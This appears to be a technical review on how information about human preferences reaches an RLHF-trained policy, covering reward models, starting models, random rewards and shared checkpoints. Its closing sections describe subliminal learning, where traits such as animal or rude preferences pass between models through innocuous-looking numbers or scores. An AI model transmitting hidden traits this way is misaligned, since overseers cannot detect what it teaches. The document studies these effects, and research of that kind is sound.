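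Noise in people's choices can sometimes help. Under the Bradley-Terry formula from the start of the report, people would choose the direct strategy on the first type 52% of the time under possibility 1 and 73% of the time under possibility 2, so enough comparisons would reveal V. Zhao and colleagues accept this but doubt that real annotators' errors reflect the strength of their preferences so reliably. They also prove that the problem remains if the odds of choosing a response are proportional to its value instead of to the exponential of its value. Collecting some absolute scores is a more dependable remedy. The number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, and the resulting policy is within a constant factor of the best.

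They suggest that comparisons may undervalue careful reasoning in this way. A model that often backtracks to check its work does better on hard problems but takes longer on easy ones without doing better. For each of 50 questions, they paired a correct answer that included backtracking with a correct answer that didn't, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Because the annotator was a language model, the experiment is only indirect evidence about human annotators.

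### Tests and events outside the model

A developer can also run the policy's programs against tests or observe what happens when the policy acts. The results, E, depend on the policy's responses and on facts about the world, W, so they add the path W → E → Π. As with the coding tests mentioned earlier, whether this is also a path from V depends on the choice of V. If V specifies which programs work, E has the same place in the diagram as human labels.

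A developer can treat a fixed collection of tests as part of R, like any other extra reward term, but can't do the same with the reactions of users who encounter the policy during training. Suppose an assistant books restaurants for users who either all prefer early dinners or all prefer late ones, with equal probability. Users keep 90% of bookings at the time they prefer and 50% of the others. If the assistant books an early table, whether the user keeps it gives 0.147 bits of information about V. The booking adds the arrow V → E, just as a label would add V → L, even though nobody has labelled a response.

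### A reward model that reads the policy

In every case so far, the reward model received only the text of a response. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a system whose reward model also takes as input the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy's network computes as it processes the response. This adds an arrow from the policy to the reward model.

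Developers often update the reward model as the policy's responses drift away from the original comparisons, but retraining it fully in every round takes a lot of compute. R2M leaves most of the reward model frozen. It adds a small component that extracts information from the policy's last-layer hidden states and combines it with the reward model's representation of the response. The weight on the policy's hidden states increases during training.

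After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as a preferred and a rejected response, without any human labeling. It then updates the new component and the final scoring layer on these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss and a second term that widens the differences between scores.

R2M therefore adds no new arrow from V. Let R₀ be the reward model, including its new component, before policy training starts. Given R₀, B, X′ and the random numbers, every later score, reward model and policy is determined. If those random numbers are independent of V, R₀, B and X′ jointly, then

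I(V;Πₜ|B,X′) ≤ I(V;R₀|B,X′).

The bound refers to the initial reward model, R₀. Replacing R₀ with the latest reward model can make the bound false, because an update might erase information from the reward model that the policy has already learned.

Huang and colleagues report that adding R2M to a standard policy-gradient method raised its win rate by between 5.2% and 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, and by 6.3% on summarisation. Since R2M used no new human labels, these gains had to come from better use of information already in the initial reward model and the policy.

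The policy's hidden states may contain a good deal of information about preferences. Huang and colleagues found that, in the deeper layers, responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels. A reward model that reads those states can therefore gain information about V. Suppose R₀ reveals only the preferred length of summaries, while the starting model's hidden states reveal the preferred units. Once the reward model learns to read those states, it can carry both bits. The second bit was already in B, so nobody has to express a new preference.

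## What does the policy's starting model already know?

The policy normally begins as a copy of the starting model, so it already has any information that model contains about people's preferences before the reward model scores any responses.

### How preferences enter the starting model

Much of the text used in pretraining shows what people want. Reviewers complain about manuals whose instructions are hard to find. Forum users thank one stranger for an answer and argue with another. To predict such passages well, a network has to learn which answers people like, even though nobody has given it labeled comparisons between responses.

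The same text contains plenty of bad answers, and the network learns to predict those too. A pretrained model can therefore carry a lot of information about V and still write responses that people dislike. Mao and colleagues make a similar point about arithmetic. A problem determines its answer, so it contains all the information about the answer, even for a model that can't solve it. They distinguish this mutual information from usable information, which is what a limited class of predictors can extract from the model's internal state. Computation can increase usable information without adding mutual information, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit that increase.

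Supervised fine-tuning is a more direct route, because people write or select the answers that the model imitates. One demonstration can convey far more than one comparison. In the earlier example with 1,024 possible ideal lengths, a comparison conveyed at most 1 bit, while a single answer from a writer who always hits the ideal length conveys all 10 bits.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline, in which demonstrations affect the policy twice, through its starting weights and through the KL penalty for moving away from them. If the reward model has learned only to check facts, it carries 0 bits about length, but the policy may still carry all 10 bits.

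### Why the starting model's habits survive

The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty, π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x), shows how much of B remains after training. To derive it, write out the objective for one prompt x:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

Then replace the reward with β log[π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x), which is the same formula rearranged. The terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

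J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the one best policy. (This assumes that the network can represent any distribution over responses.)

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z(x):

π\*(y₁|x)/π\*(y₂|x) = [π₀(y₁|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] × exp[(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β].

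If the reward model scores two responses equally, the last factor is 1, and the policy keeps the starting model's ratio between them. For example, let β = 1 and suppose there are three possible responses:

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × exp(reward) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.6 | 1 | 1.631 | 0.74 |
| y₂ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.12 |
| y₃ | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.14 |

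Training makes y₃ less likely, but y₁ is still six times as likely as y₂. The ratio would be the same at any positive β.

Let V be a fair bit indicating which of y₁ and y₂ people prefer. The starting model, B, has learned V from its training text, and gives the preferred response a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.1. The reward model scores both responses at 1 whichever people prefer, so I(V;R) is 0. The policy's distribution determines V, so I(V;Π) is 1 bit. That bit was already in B, so the conditional bound holds.

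In this example, a single response sampled from the starting model carries 0.286 bits about V, while one sampled from the trained policy carries 0.353. Training against a reward model with no information about V has made the policy's responses more informative about V, because y₃ carries no information about V and the trained policy produces it less often.

A large enough difference in reward can reverse the starting model's ranking of the two responses. For the trained policy to make y₂ as likely as y₁, the reward model has to score y₂ higher by β log 6, or about 1.8β. If the starting model makes a response only a billionth as likely as its usual answer, the reward model has to score that response about 20.7β higher to make the two equally likely. A response with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward.

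Without the penalty, the objective no longer determines the ratio. A policy earns the maximum reward of 1 if it always writes y₁, always writes y₂, or mixes the two in any proportion. The ratio then depends on the training algorithm and the starting model.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) analyses an update that multiplies each probability by exp(η × advantage), where η is the step size, and then rescales. Suppose we apply it to whole responses, with the exact average reward as the baseline. Equally scored responses get the same factor at every step, so the 6:1 ratio stays the same. After T steps, the policy is the same as the best penalised policy with β = 1/(ηT), so stopping early has the same effect as a penalty.

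With ordinary gradient ascent, removing the penalty in the example exaggerates the starting model's preference for y₁ over y₂ instead of erasing it. This calculation gives each response its own adjustable number and makes the response's probability proportional to the exponential of that number, as Razin and colleagues do in some of their proofs. Each number then changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. Both y₁ and y₂ start with an advantage of 0.3, but the number for y₁ initially rises at a rate of 0.18 and the number for y₂ at only 0.03. By the time the probability of y₃ has fallen to 1%, y₁ is about 33 times as likely as y₂, and the ratio grows without limit with further training. Real networks share weights between responses, so neither this calculation nor the previous one describes them exactly.

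### One reward model, several starting models

The formula implies that different starting models become different policies when trained against the same reward model. Razin and colleagues show that the starting model also affects how fast training works.

Their explanation uses reward variance, which measures how much the scores of the policy's own responses to a prompt differ. If all the likely responses get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of the variance. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to a single excellent response and 0 to everything else. If a starting model writes that response 10% of the time, the variance is 0.09. If it writes that response once in a million times, the variance is about 0.000001 and,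 other things being equal, the minimum training time is about 45 times longer.

So no reward model is best for every starting model. Suppose there are two excellent responses, and one reward model rewards only the first while another rewards only the second. A starting model that almost never writes the first response learns extremely slowly from the first reward model and quickly from the second. The reverse is true for a starting model that almost never writes the second response. Razin and colleagues prove this for starting models that are equally good on average.

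They also tested it with language models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families and four public reward models. A fifth reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for people's true preferences. The reward model that led to the highest true reward varied with the starting model.

Another experiment used ArmoRM's scores squeezed closer together. The squeezing is reversible and preserves their order, so the squeezed scores carry as much information as the originals and rank every pair correctly. Yet a Pythia model improved more slowly with them than with learned reward models that correctly ranked at most 66% of pairs of its own responses.

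These experiments show that the policy depends on B even when R is known, which is necessary for the path V → B → Π to carry information. They didn't measure how much information B contains about V.

### Rewards from a coin toss

A stricter test is to make the reward independent of everything, so that any improvement must come from another source. Researchers have done this with mathematics problems, where V corresponds to which answers are correct, so the results apply to preferences only by analogy.

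In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards of 0 or 1 decided by a coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8%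 to 15.2%, so encouraging this habit helps only if the model is good at it.

The training method, GRPO, compares each response's score with the average for its group, so with random rewards every response has an average advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, as the reason random rewards can still strengthen a habit. With a limit of 20%, a token can go from 50% to 60%, or from 1% to 1.2%, so tokens that were already likely have more room to rise. When they switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement.

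Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tried to replicate the effect with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under random rewards, GRPO raised the model's accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another, while two algorithms that follow the true policy gradient more closely left it flat. They also ran GRPO on a simple choice between two equally good options, with no language model involved, and the policy drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start.

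Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any problem in a newer set. When Wu and colleagues generated fresh arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the chat format, since the untrained model did better without it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internal activations and also attributes the gains to memorised answers.

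Chen and colleagues dispute both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. In their account, stronger models benefit more because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random.

Mao and colleagues tested whether response quality alone could explain the difference. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one after a further 5 billion tokens of more selective data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses to arithmetic problems, and coin tosses decided the rewards. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, with 16 runs per combination.

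| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Accuracy in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one when both were trained on the same responses with the same rewards. Only the starting model differed, so it must explain the larger gain. This is the clearest evidence here for the arrow B → Π, although results varied a great deal between runs.

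The prompts mattered too. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. One checkpoint's accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

Pretraining also affected how well the model could learn from correct rewards. An early checkpoint, after 34 billion tokens, gained only 0.4 points on average from correct rewards. By the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the model gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. The large average gain from random rewards described earlier appeared only after the switch to more selective data. These results are about arithmetic and don't show whether pretraining data shapes a model's values in the same way.

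*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the cause of the gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. But it finds agreement among them that a strong starting model is important. *Mirage or Method?* similarly concludes that such effects depend on whether the pretrained model is already good at the task.

If the analogy holds, a reward model that carries no information about some preference could still change how often the policy satisfies it. Suppose a starting model is polite in 65% of its answers. Training that strengthens its most common habits could raise this to 95%, even if the reward model's scores don't depend on politeness. The same training could also strengthen a common habit that people dislike.

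### Two theories without an informed starting model

Two 2026 papers derive limits on AI training from the amount of information people supply. Both rely on assumptions that may not hold when training starts from a pretrained model.

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a proxy reward r̂ must carry about the true reward r\* to be safe to optimise. In their model, the environment determines the probability of each outcome under each policy. A very capable agent knows the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Suppose the expected true reward of that policy is at least s, a safety threshold. According to their main theorem,

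I(r\*;r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(s ‖ q).

Each outcome has a highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and p is the largest of these averages. The number q is the average true reward, plus half the standard deviation, when the agent optimises the best reward function anyone could choose without information. The divergence is between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and q. If s = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p is one in a million, the divergence is 4.0 bits and the proxy needs about 4 million bits. That would take at least 21 million comparisons with a 25% error rate.

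The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed. A second version relaxes this by letting groups of similar outcomes share a reward. Both versions also assume that r\* is independent of the set of outcome distributions that the environment allows.

That last assumption fits poorly with a world that people have shaped. People spend much of their effort making the outcomes they want easier to reach and the ones they fear harder to reach. Clean water is easy to get in most cities because people laid pipes, and nerve gas is hard to get because people banned it. Someone who knew only which outcomes were attainable could infer a good deal about what people want.

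A contrived example shows that the theorem can fail without this assumption. It has 1,000 pairs of outcomes, each with an A and a B, plus one extra outcome. A separate fair coin flip makes each outcome good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). The environment makes only one pair attainable. If the extra outcome is good, the attainable pair is chosen at random from those in which A is good and B is bad. Otherwise, it is chosen at random from those in which B is good and A is bad. A fixed default policy also leads to the good outcome in the attainable pair, so the safety threshold can be 1.

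Here a proxy reward needs only 1 bit, which specifies whether every A ranks above every B or the reverse. An agent that optimises this proxy always gets the good outcome. But according to the theorem's formula, with s = 1, q = 0.75 and p = 1/1,000, the proxy would need 415 bits. One bit is enough because the environment supplies the rest of the information.

However, an agent that knows what people want isn't necessarily safe. The agent in the theorem maximises r̂ even if everything it knows about the world suggests that r̂ is wrong. One possible remedy that Marklund and colleagues list is for the agent to keep updating its proxy reward as it learns about the designer's wishes from the environment.

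Marklund and colleagues' model also does not include an informed starting model. Its safe baseline is an "uninformed" policy, such as an untrained network, which carries no information about r\* or the environment. A fixed numbering breaks ties between policies that earn the same proxy reward, whereas training with a KL penalty preserves the starting model's probability ratios between responses with equal reward. Marklund and colleagues do prove that with a strong enough KL penalty, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the baseline, but the reference policy in that theorem is uninformed too. Their lower bound on the proxy's information therefore does not bound how much RLHF has to learn from comparisons when the starting model already carries information about r\*.

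*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) assumes that all information about the target reaches the trained model through human supervision, S. The target, S and the trained model then form a Markov chain, so the data-processing inequality applies. If S doesn't carry enough information about the target, some error remains however large the model or the dataset is.

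Whether a pretrained model fits this assumption depends on what S includes. Rodriguez Dominguez counts curated text, demonstrations, labels and rankings as human supervision. If S includes all the pretraining text, the assumption is plausible, but the limit is far higher than the comparisons alone would give. If S is only the comparisons, information in the pretrained model can reach the policy without passing through S.

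One of the paper's experiments tests whether a pretrained model's likelihoods can add information to human comparisons. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 comparisons from a public dataset and tested them on 300 others. A hybrid score combined each reward model's score with the log-probability that another language model, TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, gave the response. The best hybrid picked the preferred response more often than the reward model alone in all three cases:

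| Reward model | Human comparisons only | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 39.9% | 45.8% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.3% | 44.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 44.1% | 46.5% |

All six accuracies are below the 50% expected from chance. Adding pure noise could also move a score of 39.9% towards 50%, so the improvement is no evidence that TinyLlama added information about preferences. If the reward models gave a definite verdict on every pair, with errors equally common in both directions, the rise from 39.9% to 45.8% in the first row would mean that information fell from 0.030 to 0.005 bits per verdict. The lower score carries more information because reversing its verdicts would make them right 60.1% of the time. A reversed sign in the code or ties counted as errors could produce accuracies this low.

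The pattern is also inconsistent. With training sets of 2,000 to 16,000 comparisons, the reward model alone beat the hybrid in 4 of 12 cases, and all the accuracies were again below 50%.

A test on school maths problems gave a clearer result. A reward model alone picked the correct solution in 69.6% of pairs, and adding a signal that revealed the correct one raised this to 100%. This confirms that an informative extra signal can remove the limit, but only in a case where the signal was the answer itself and the target was correctness, not preference.

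Even the "human-only" reward models in the preference experiment were pretrained on large amounts of text before they were trained on the comparisons, so their scores could also contain information from outside the preference data.

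## What changes when the policy and reward model share a starting model?

A reward model, like a policy, usually starts as a pretrained language model, and both may start from the same model, B. If so, information in B can reach the policy both through the policy's initial weights and through the reward model's scores.

### How developers share models

As Swamy and colleagues noted, developers often start the policy and reward model from the same checkpoint. This is convenient because the reward model then needs only a new final layer.

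Some recent systems go further and use the policy's own model as the judge. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model on its own votes about responses, guided by written principles. DeepSeek did this for open-ended requests, where hard-coding a check is impractical.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a closer form of sharing. On tasks that are hard to verify, the policy network itself evaluates responses against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. The developers no longer train a separate reward model that outputs a single number. Their reasons are that the network can apply its reasoning ability to judging, which makes the scores more robust, and that the method needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

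Other developers use someone else's reward model, as in the *Rufus-Air* recipe. The DeepSeek reports show that the policy and reward model share a starting model in major systems, but they come from one company, so they don't show how common this is.

When one network does both jobs, the original inequality becomes trivial. If R is the judge's weights and rubrics, and Π is the policy's weights, then Π is simply a part of R. I(V;Π) can't exceed I(V;R), whatever the weights contain and wherever it came from. An informative bound has to go back to the inputs. If the human annotations and rubrics, A, are the only new source of information about V, then

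I(V;Π|B,X′) ≤ I(V;A|B,X′).

### How sharing inflates I(V;R)

Recall the example in which V is two fair bits, one for short summaries and one for metric units. The comparisons reveal the first bit, and the starting model's habitual units match the second 90% of the time. This time, the reward model also starts from B and keeps its habit about units. The policy learns the preferred length and keeps the same habit, so

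I(V;R) = I(V;Π) = 1 + 0.531 = 1.531 bits.

The unconditional inequality now holds with equality, but I(V;R) overstates the information learned from the labels by 0.531 bits. Conditioning on B gives the right amount, I(V;R|B) = I(V;Π|B) = 1 bit.

The policy and the reward model always agree about units, and would have done so without any reinforcement learning, because B is a common cause of both. A developer who tested the two models and saw this agreement might wrongly conclude that the reward model had taught the policy which units to use.

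R and Π would also agree if B's habit had nothing to do with what people want. If a coin toss had decided the habit, for example, R and Π would share 2 bits of information, but only 1 bit would be about V. Agreement between a policy and its reward model is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

### How the starting model becomes informative

Sharing a starting model can matter even if B alone carries no information about V, because the reward model depends on both B and the labels. For example, suppose V is a fair bit that indicates whether people want short or long answers. Some starting models make casual answers short and formal answers long, and others do the reverse. B is an independent fair bit that indicates which kind the developers have.

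People compare a casual answer with a formal one, both written by the starting model B, and choose between them by length. The reward model records only the tone of the chosen answer. The policy learns to use that tone and still pairs tone with length as B does. The four rows below are equally likely.

| People want (V) | B's casual answers are | Tone that wins (R) | Policy's answers (Π) |
|---|---|---|---|
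| Short | Short | Casual | Short |
| Short | Long | Formal | Short |
| Long | Short | Formal | Long |
| Long | Long | Casual | Long |

If we write short and casual as 0, and long and formal as 1, R is the exclusive-or of V and B, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Whichever tone wins, people are equally likely to want short or long answers. The policy combines R with B and recovers V:

I(V;R) = 0 bits, I(V;Π) = 1 bit.

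For someone who knows B, the winning tone also reveals V, so

I(V;R|B) = I(V;Π|B) = 1 bit.

The bypass information is 1 bit, even though everything the policy has learned about V came from the labels. B is only needed to decode the reward model's record.

A policy with a different starting model would lack that key. If a separate coin toss decided how the policy paired tone with length, then after training against the same reward model it would give people the length they want only half the time, and I(V;Π) would be 0.

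The example proves that such a gap can exist, but not that it is common. The gap shrinks if starting models are alike. If 95% of them wrote short answers when casual, R alone would carry 0.714 bits about V, and the bypass information would fall to 0.286 bits.

The size of the gap also depends on what R stands for. In the example, R is a rule for scoring tone. If R is instead the reward model's weights, it may reveal which starting model they came from. If the reward model consists of B's frozen weights plus an adapter, R contains B, so conditioning on R closes every path through B. If the prompts are independent and no other route links V to Π, I(V;Π) ≤ I(V;R) holds again, but only because I(V;R) now includes all of B's information about V. I(V;R) may therefore be a very loose limit on what the labels contributed.

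### Value biases that reward models inherit

Christian, Thompson and colleagues found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) that real reward models keep traces of their starting models. They compared ten high-ranking public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing (such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half about the worst.

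The words came from dictionaries that psychologists use to classify language by the values it expresses. Agency words, such as "success", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love", concern relationships. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. These differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

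Communion words scored highly in both model families. On average, the 10 top-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included 5 communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The ten models differed in size and training as well as in their starting models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped closing. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000.

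More data helped less in other cases. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between public Llama- and Gemma-based reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

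The Llama and Gemma language models already differed in the same way before reward modelling, in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words. This was true both after instruction tuning and after pretraining alone. Christian and colleagues also used the formula for the best policy in reverse to find a reward that would turn one language model into another. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

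Because the controlled runs used the same comparisons, the differences between the resulting reward models must come from B. But this doesn't establish how much information R carries about V, because the experiments didn't determine which family's values are closer to what people want. They also didn't test policies trained on these reward models.

The formula does suggest what a shared bias could do to a policy. Suppose the labels contain nothing about the choice between two responses, but the reward model keeps some of the starting model's preference, so that r(x, y) = λ log π₀(y|x). The best policy is then

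π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + λ/β).

The starting model's preference counts twice, once in the reward and once in the KL penalty. If λ and β are both 0.5 and the starting model makes y₁ three times as likely as y₂, the trained policy makes y₁ nine times as likely. The ratio would be three if the reward model scored both equally, and one if it had inherited an equally strong preference for y₂ from a different starting model.

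### What neither model contains

If information can bypass the reward model, we might expect the policy to make up for whatever the labels left out. It can do so only if the missing information is in one of its other inputs. Leaving prompts aside, the earlier bound was

I(V;Π) ≤ I(V;B) + I(V;R|B).

V could also include a third fair bit, for whether speakers of a rarely written language want formal or informal replies. If B and R together carry no information about this bit, neither does the policy. V → R → Π is still not a Markov chain, because B has information about units that isn't in the labels, but that information doesn't help with the third bit.

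A reward model with a different starting model could fill some of the gaps. In the units example, suppose the second starting model's habit also matches people's preference 90% of the time, with errors independent of B's. Together, the two habits carry 0.742 bits about the preferred units, as in the earlier example of two groups of raters. When both models start from B, the only habit is B's, which carries 0.531 bits.

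Sharing a starting model also makes errors harder to notice. If the policy and the reward model both start from B, they are wrong about units at the same time, so comparing the policy's answers with the reward model's scores never exposes the error. With separate starting models, they would disagree about units 18% of the time and both be wrong only 1% of the time.

### Subliminal learning

In the exclusive-or example, a signal is meaningless by itself but informative to a model with the right starting point. Something similar may happen in practice in subliminal learning, where a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output appears unrelated to the trait.

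In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred a particular animal write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that mentioned the animal and fine-tuned a student model on the rest, and the student often came to prefer the same animal. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation, in which training on the teacher's output moves a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between independently initialised models, so a shared starting point seemed to be necessary.

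*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) instead attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that trains a small adapter rather than the whole network. The adapter's rank determines how many adjustable numbers it has. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weak or absent at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights.

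Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the context. They fine-tuned one student with Qwen's usual system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported results that conflict with both explanations. They found transfer when they trained all 160 million weights of Pythia-160M with the simplest form of gradient descent, so transfer doesn't require the adapter. The result doesn't refute what Nief and colleagues observed in Qwen, which is over 40 times larger and had already learned to follow instructions.

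They also varied what the teacher and student shared. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the typical gain over a matched control when that happened.

| Models | What differed | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Nothing | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
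| Pythia | Initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Nothing | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Initial weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights, but transfer through numbers was much stronger between copies of the same model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

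Tang and colleagues, however, found that sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage in on-policy distillation, where the student writes ordinary text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This method gives the student far more information than a single score does. The teacher's probabilities can also carry the preference directly, because they include probabilities for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten likeliest tokens at each position, removing those names cut transfer sharply.

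None of these results violates the data-processing inequality, because a list of numbers can carry information about the teacher's preference even though people may see nothing about animals in it. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. These sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

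The numbers also depend less on the starting model than R does in the exclusive-or example. If a student's starting model is independent of the teacher and its trait, then trait → numbers → student is a Markov chain, so anything the student learns about the trait must be in the numbers. The weak transfer between different models suggests that the numbers carry some information on their own, and that copies of the same model can use more of it.

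The trait that transfers can also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities or animals, and used students with the same starting model. In 678 of 900 cases, training raised the probability of another trait by a larger factor than it raised the probability of the teacher's trait. For example, one teacher that preferred emerald had a larger effect on its student's preference for green than on its preference for emerald. Testing only for the teacher's trait can therefore miss information that has transferred.

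### Tests with preference labels and scores

A reward model doesn't write the text that the policy learns from, so tests in which the student writes its own text are more relevant to RLHF. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used copies of Qwen 2.5 7B as student and judge. The student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. They calculated how much more likely the judge was to produce each sequence when its instructions said that it loved a certain animal. For each prompt, the sequence with the largest increase became the preferred response, and the one with the smallest became the rejected response. They then trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

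To check that the labels caused any change, Magistrali and colleagues trained a second student with the labels swapped. The first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did on 82% of test questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas, which is close to chance. Each selection could convey up to 4.3 bits, because there are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst from five sequences, although Magistrali and colleagues describe each comparison as carrying one bit.

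Subtracting the judge's neutral scores also removes almost everything except the trait, which an ordinary reward would not do. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) kept the full score. The students had 1 to 2 billion weights, wrote made-up words or numbers, and were trained with GRPO. The judge was the student's own starting model with an added preference for one animal, and the reward was the log probability the judge assigned to the text. Each run had a matching student trained with a judge that preferred a different animal.

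The students moved towards their judges' animals in 17 of 46 valid conditions, at a 5% false-discovery rate. The effects were small. Where transfer occurred, the ratio between the probabilities of the two animal names typically differed by 2% to 18% between the paired students. The students' sampled answers rarely changed. In two conditions, Kim and Choi replaced the rewards with the average of the two judges' scores. The policies changed as much as before, but the transfer disappeared, so the difference between the judges' scores must have caused the transfer.

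Sharing the same model mattered in Kim and Choi's experiments. They detected transfer when the judge was the student's own model, but not in any of the 46 conditions with judges from the other model family, or in 16 tests with larger judges, some from the student's own family. These other judges' preferences also affected their scores, but raised the scores of different responses. Some transfer may have gone undetected, since the effects were small even with the student's own model as judge.

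One result resembles the exclusive-or example. Before training, Kim and Choi predicted whether the scores would first push a student towards the judge's animal or away from it. They multiplied two signs, one that depended on which responses the judge favoured and one that depended on how the student's own preference responded to a change in its internal state. The product gave the correct direction for 48 of 66 pairs of animals, compared with the 33 expected from guessing. Multiplying two signs is the same operation as an exclusive-or, so the direction of the first push depends on the judge and the student together. The prediction covers only the start of training, because the direction can reverse later.

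They also tested judges that valued rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the students still wrote only made-up words or numbers. By the end of training, 6 of 12 conditions showed clear transfer, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. The students' implied choices between answers changed by no more than about one percentage point.

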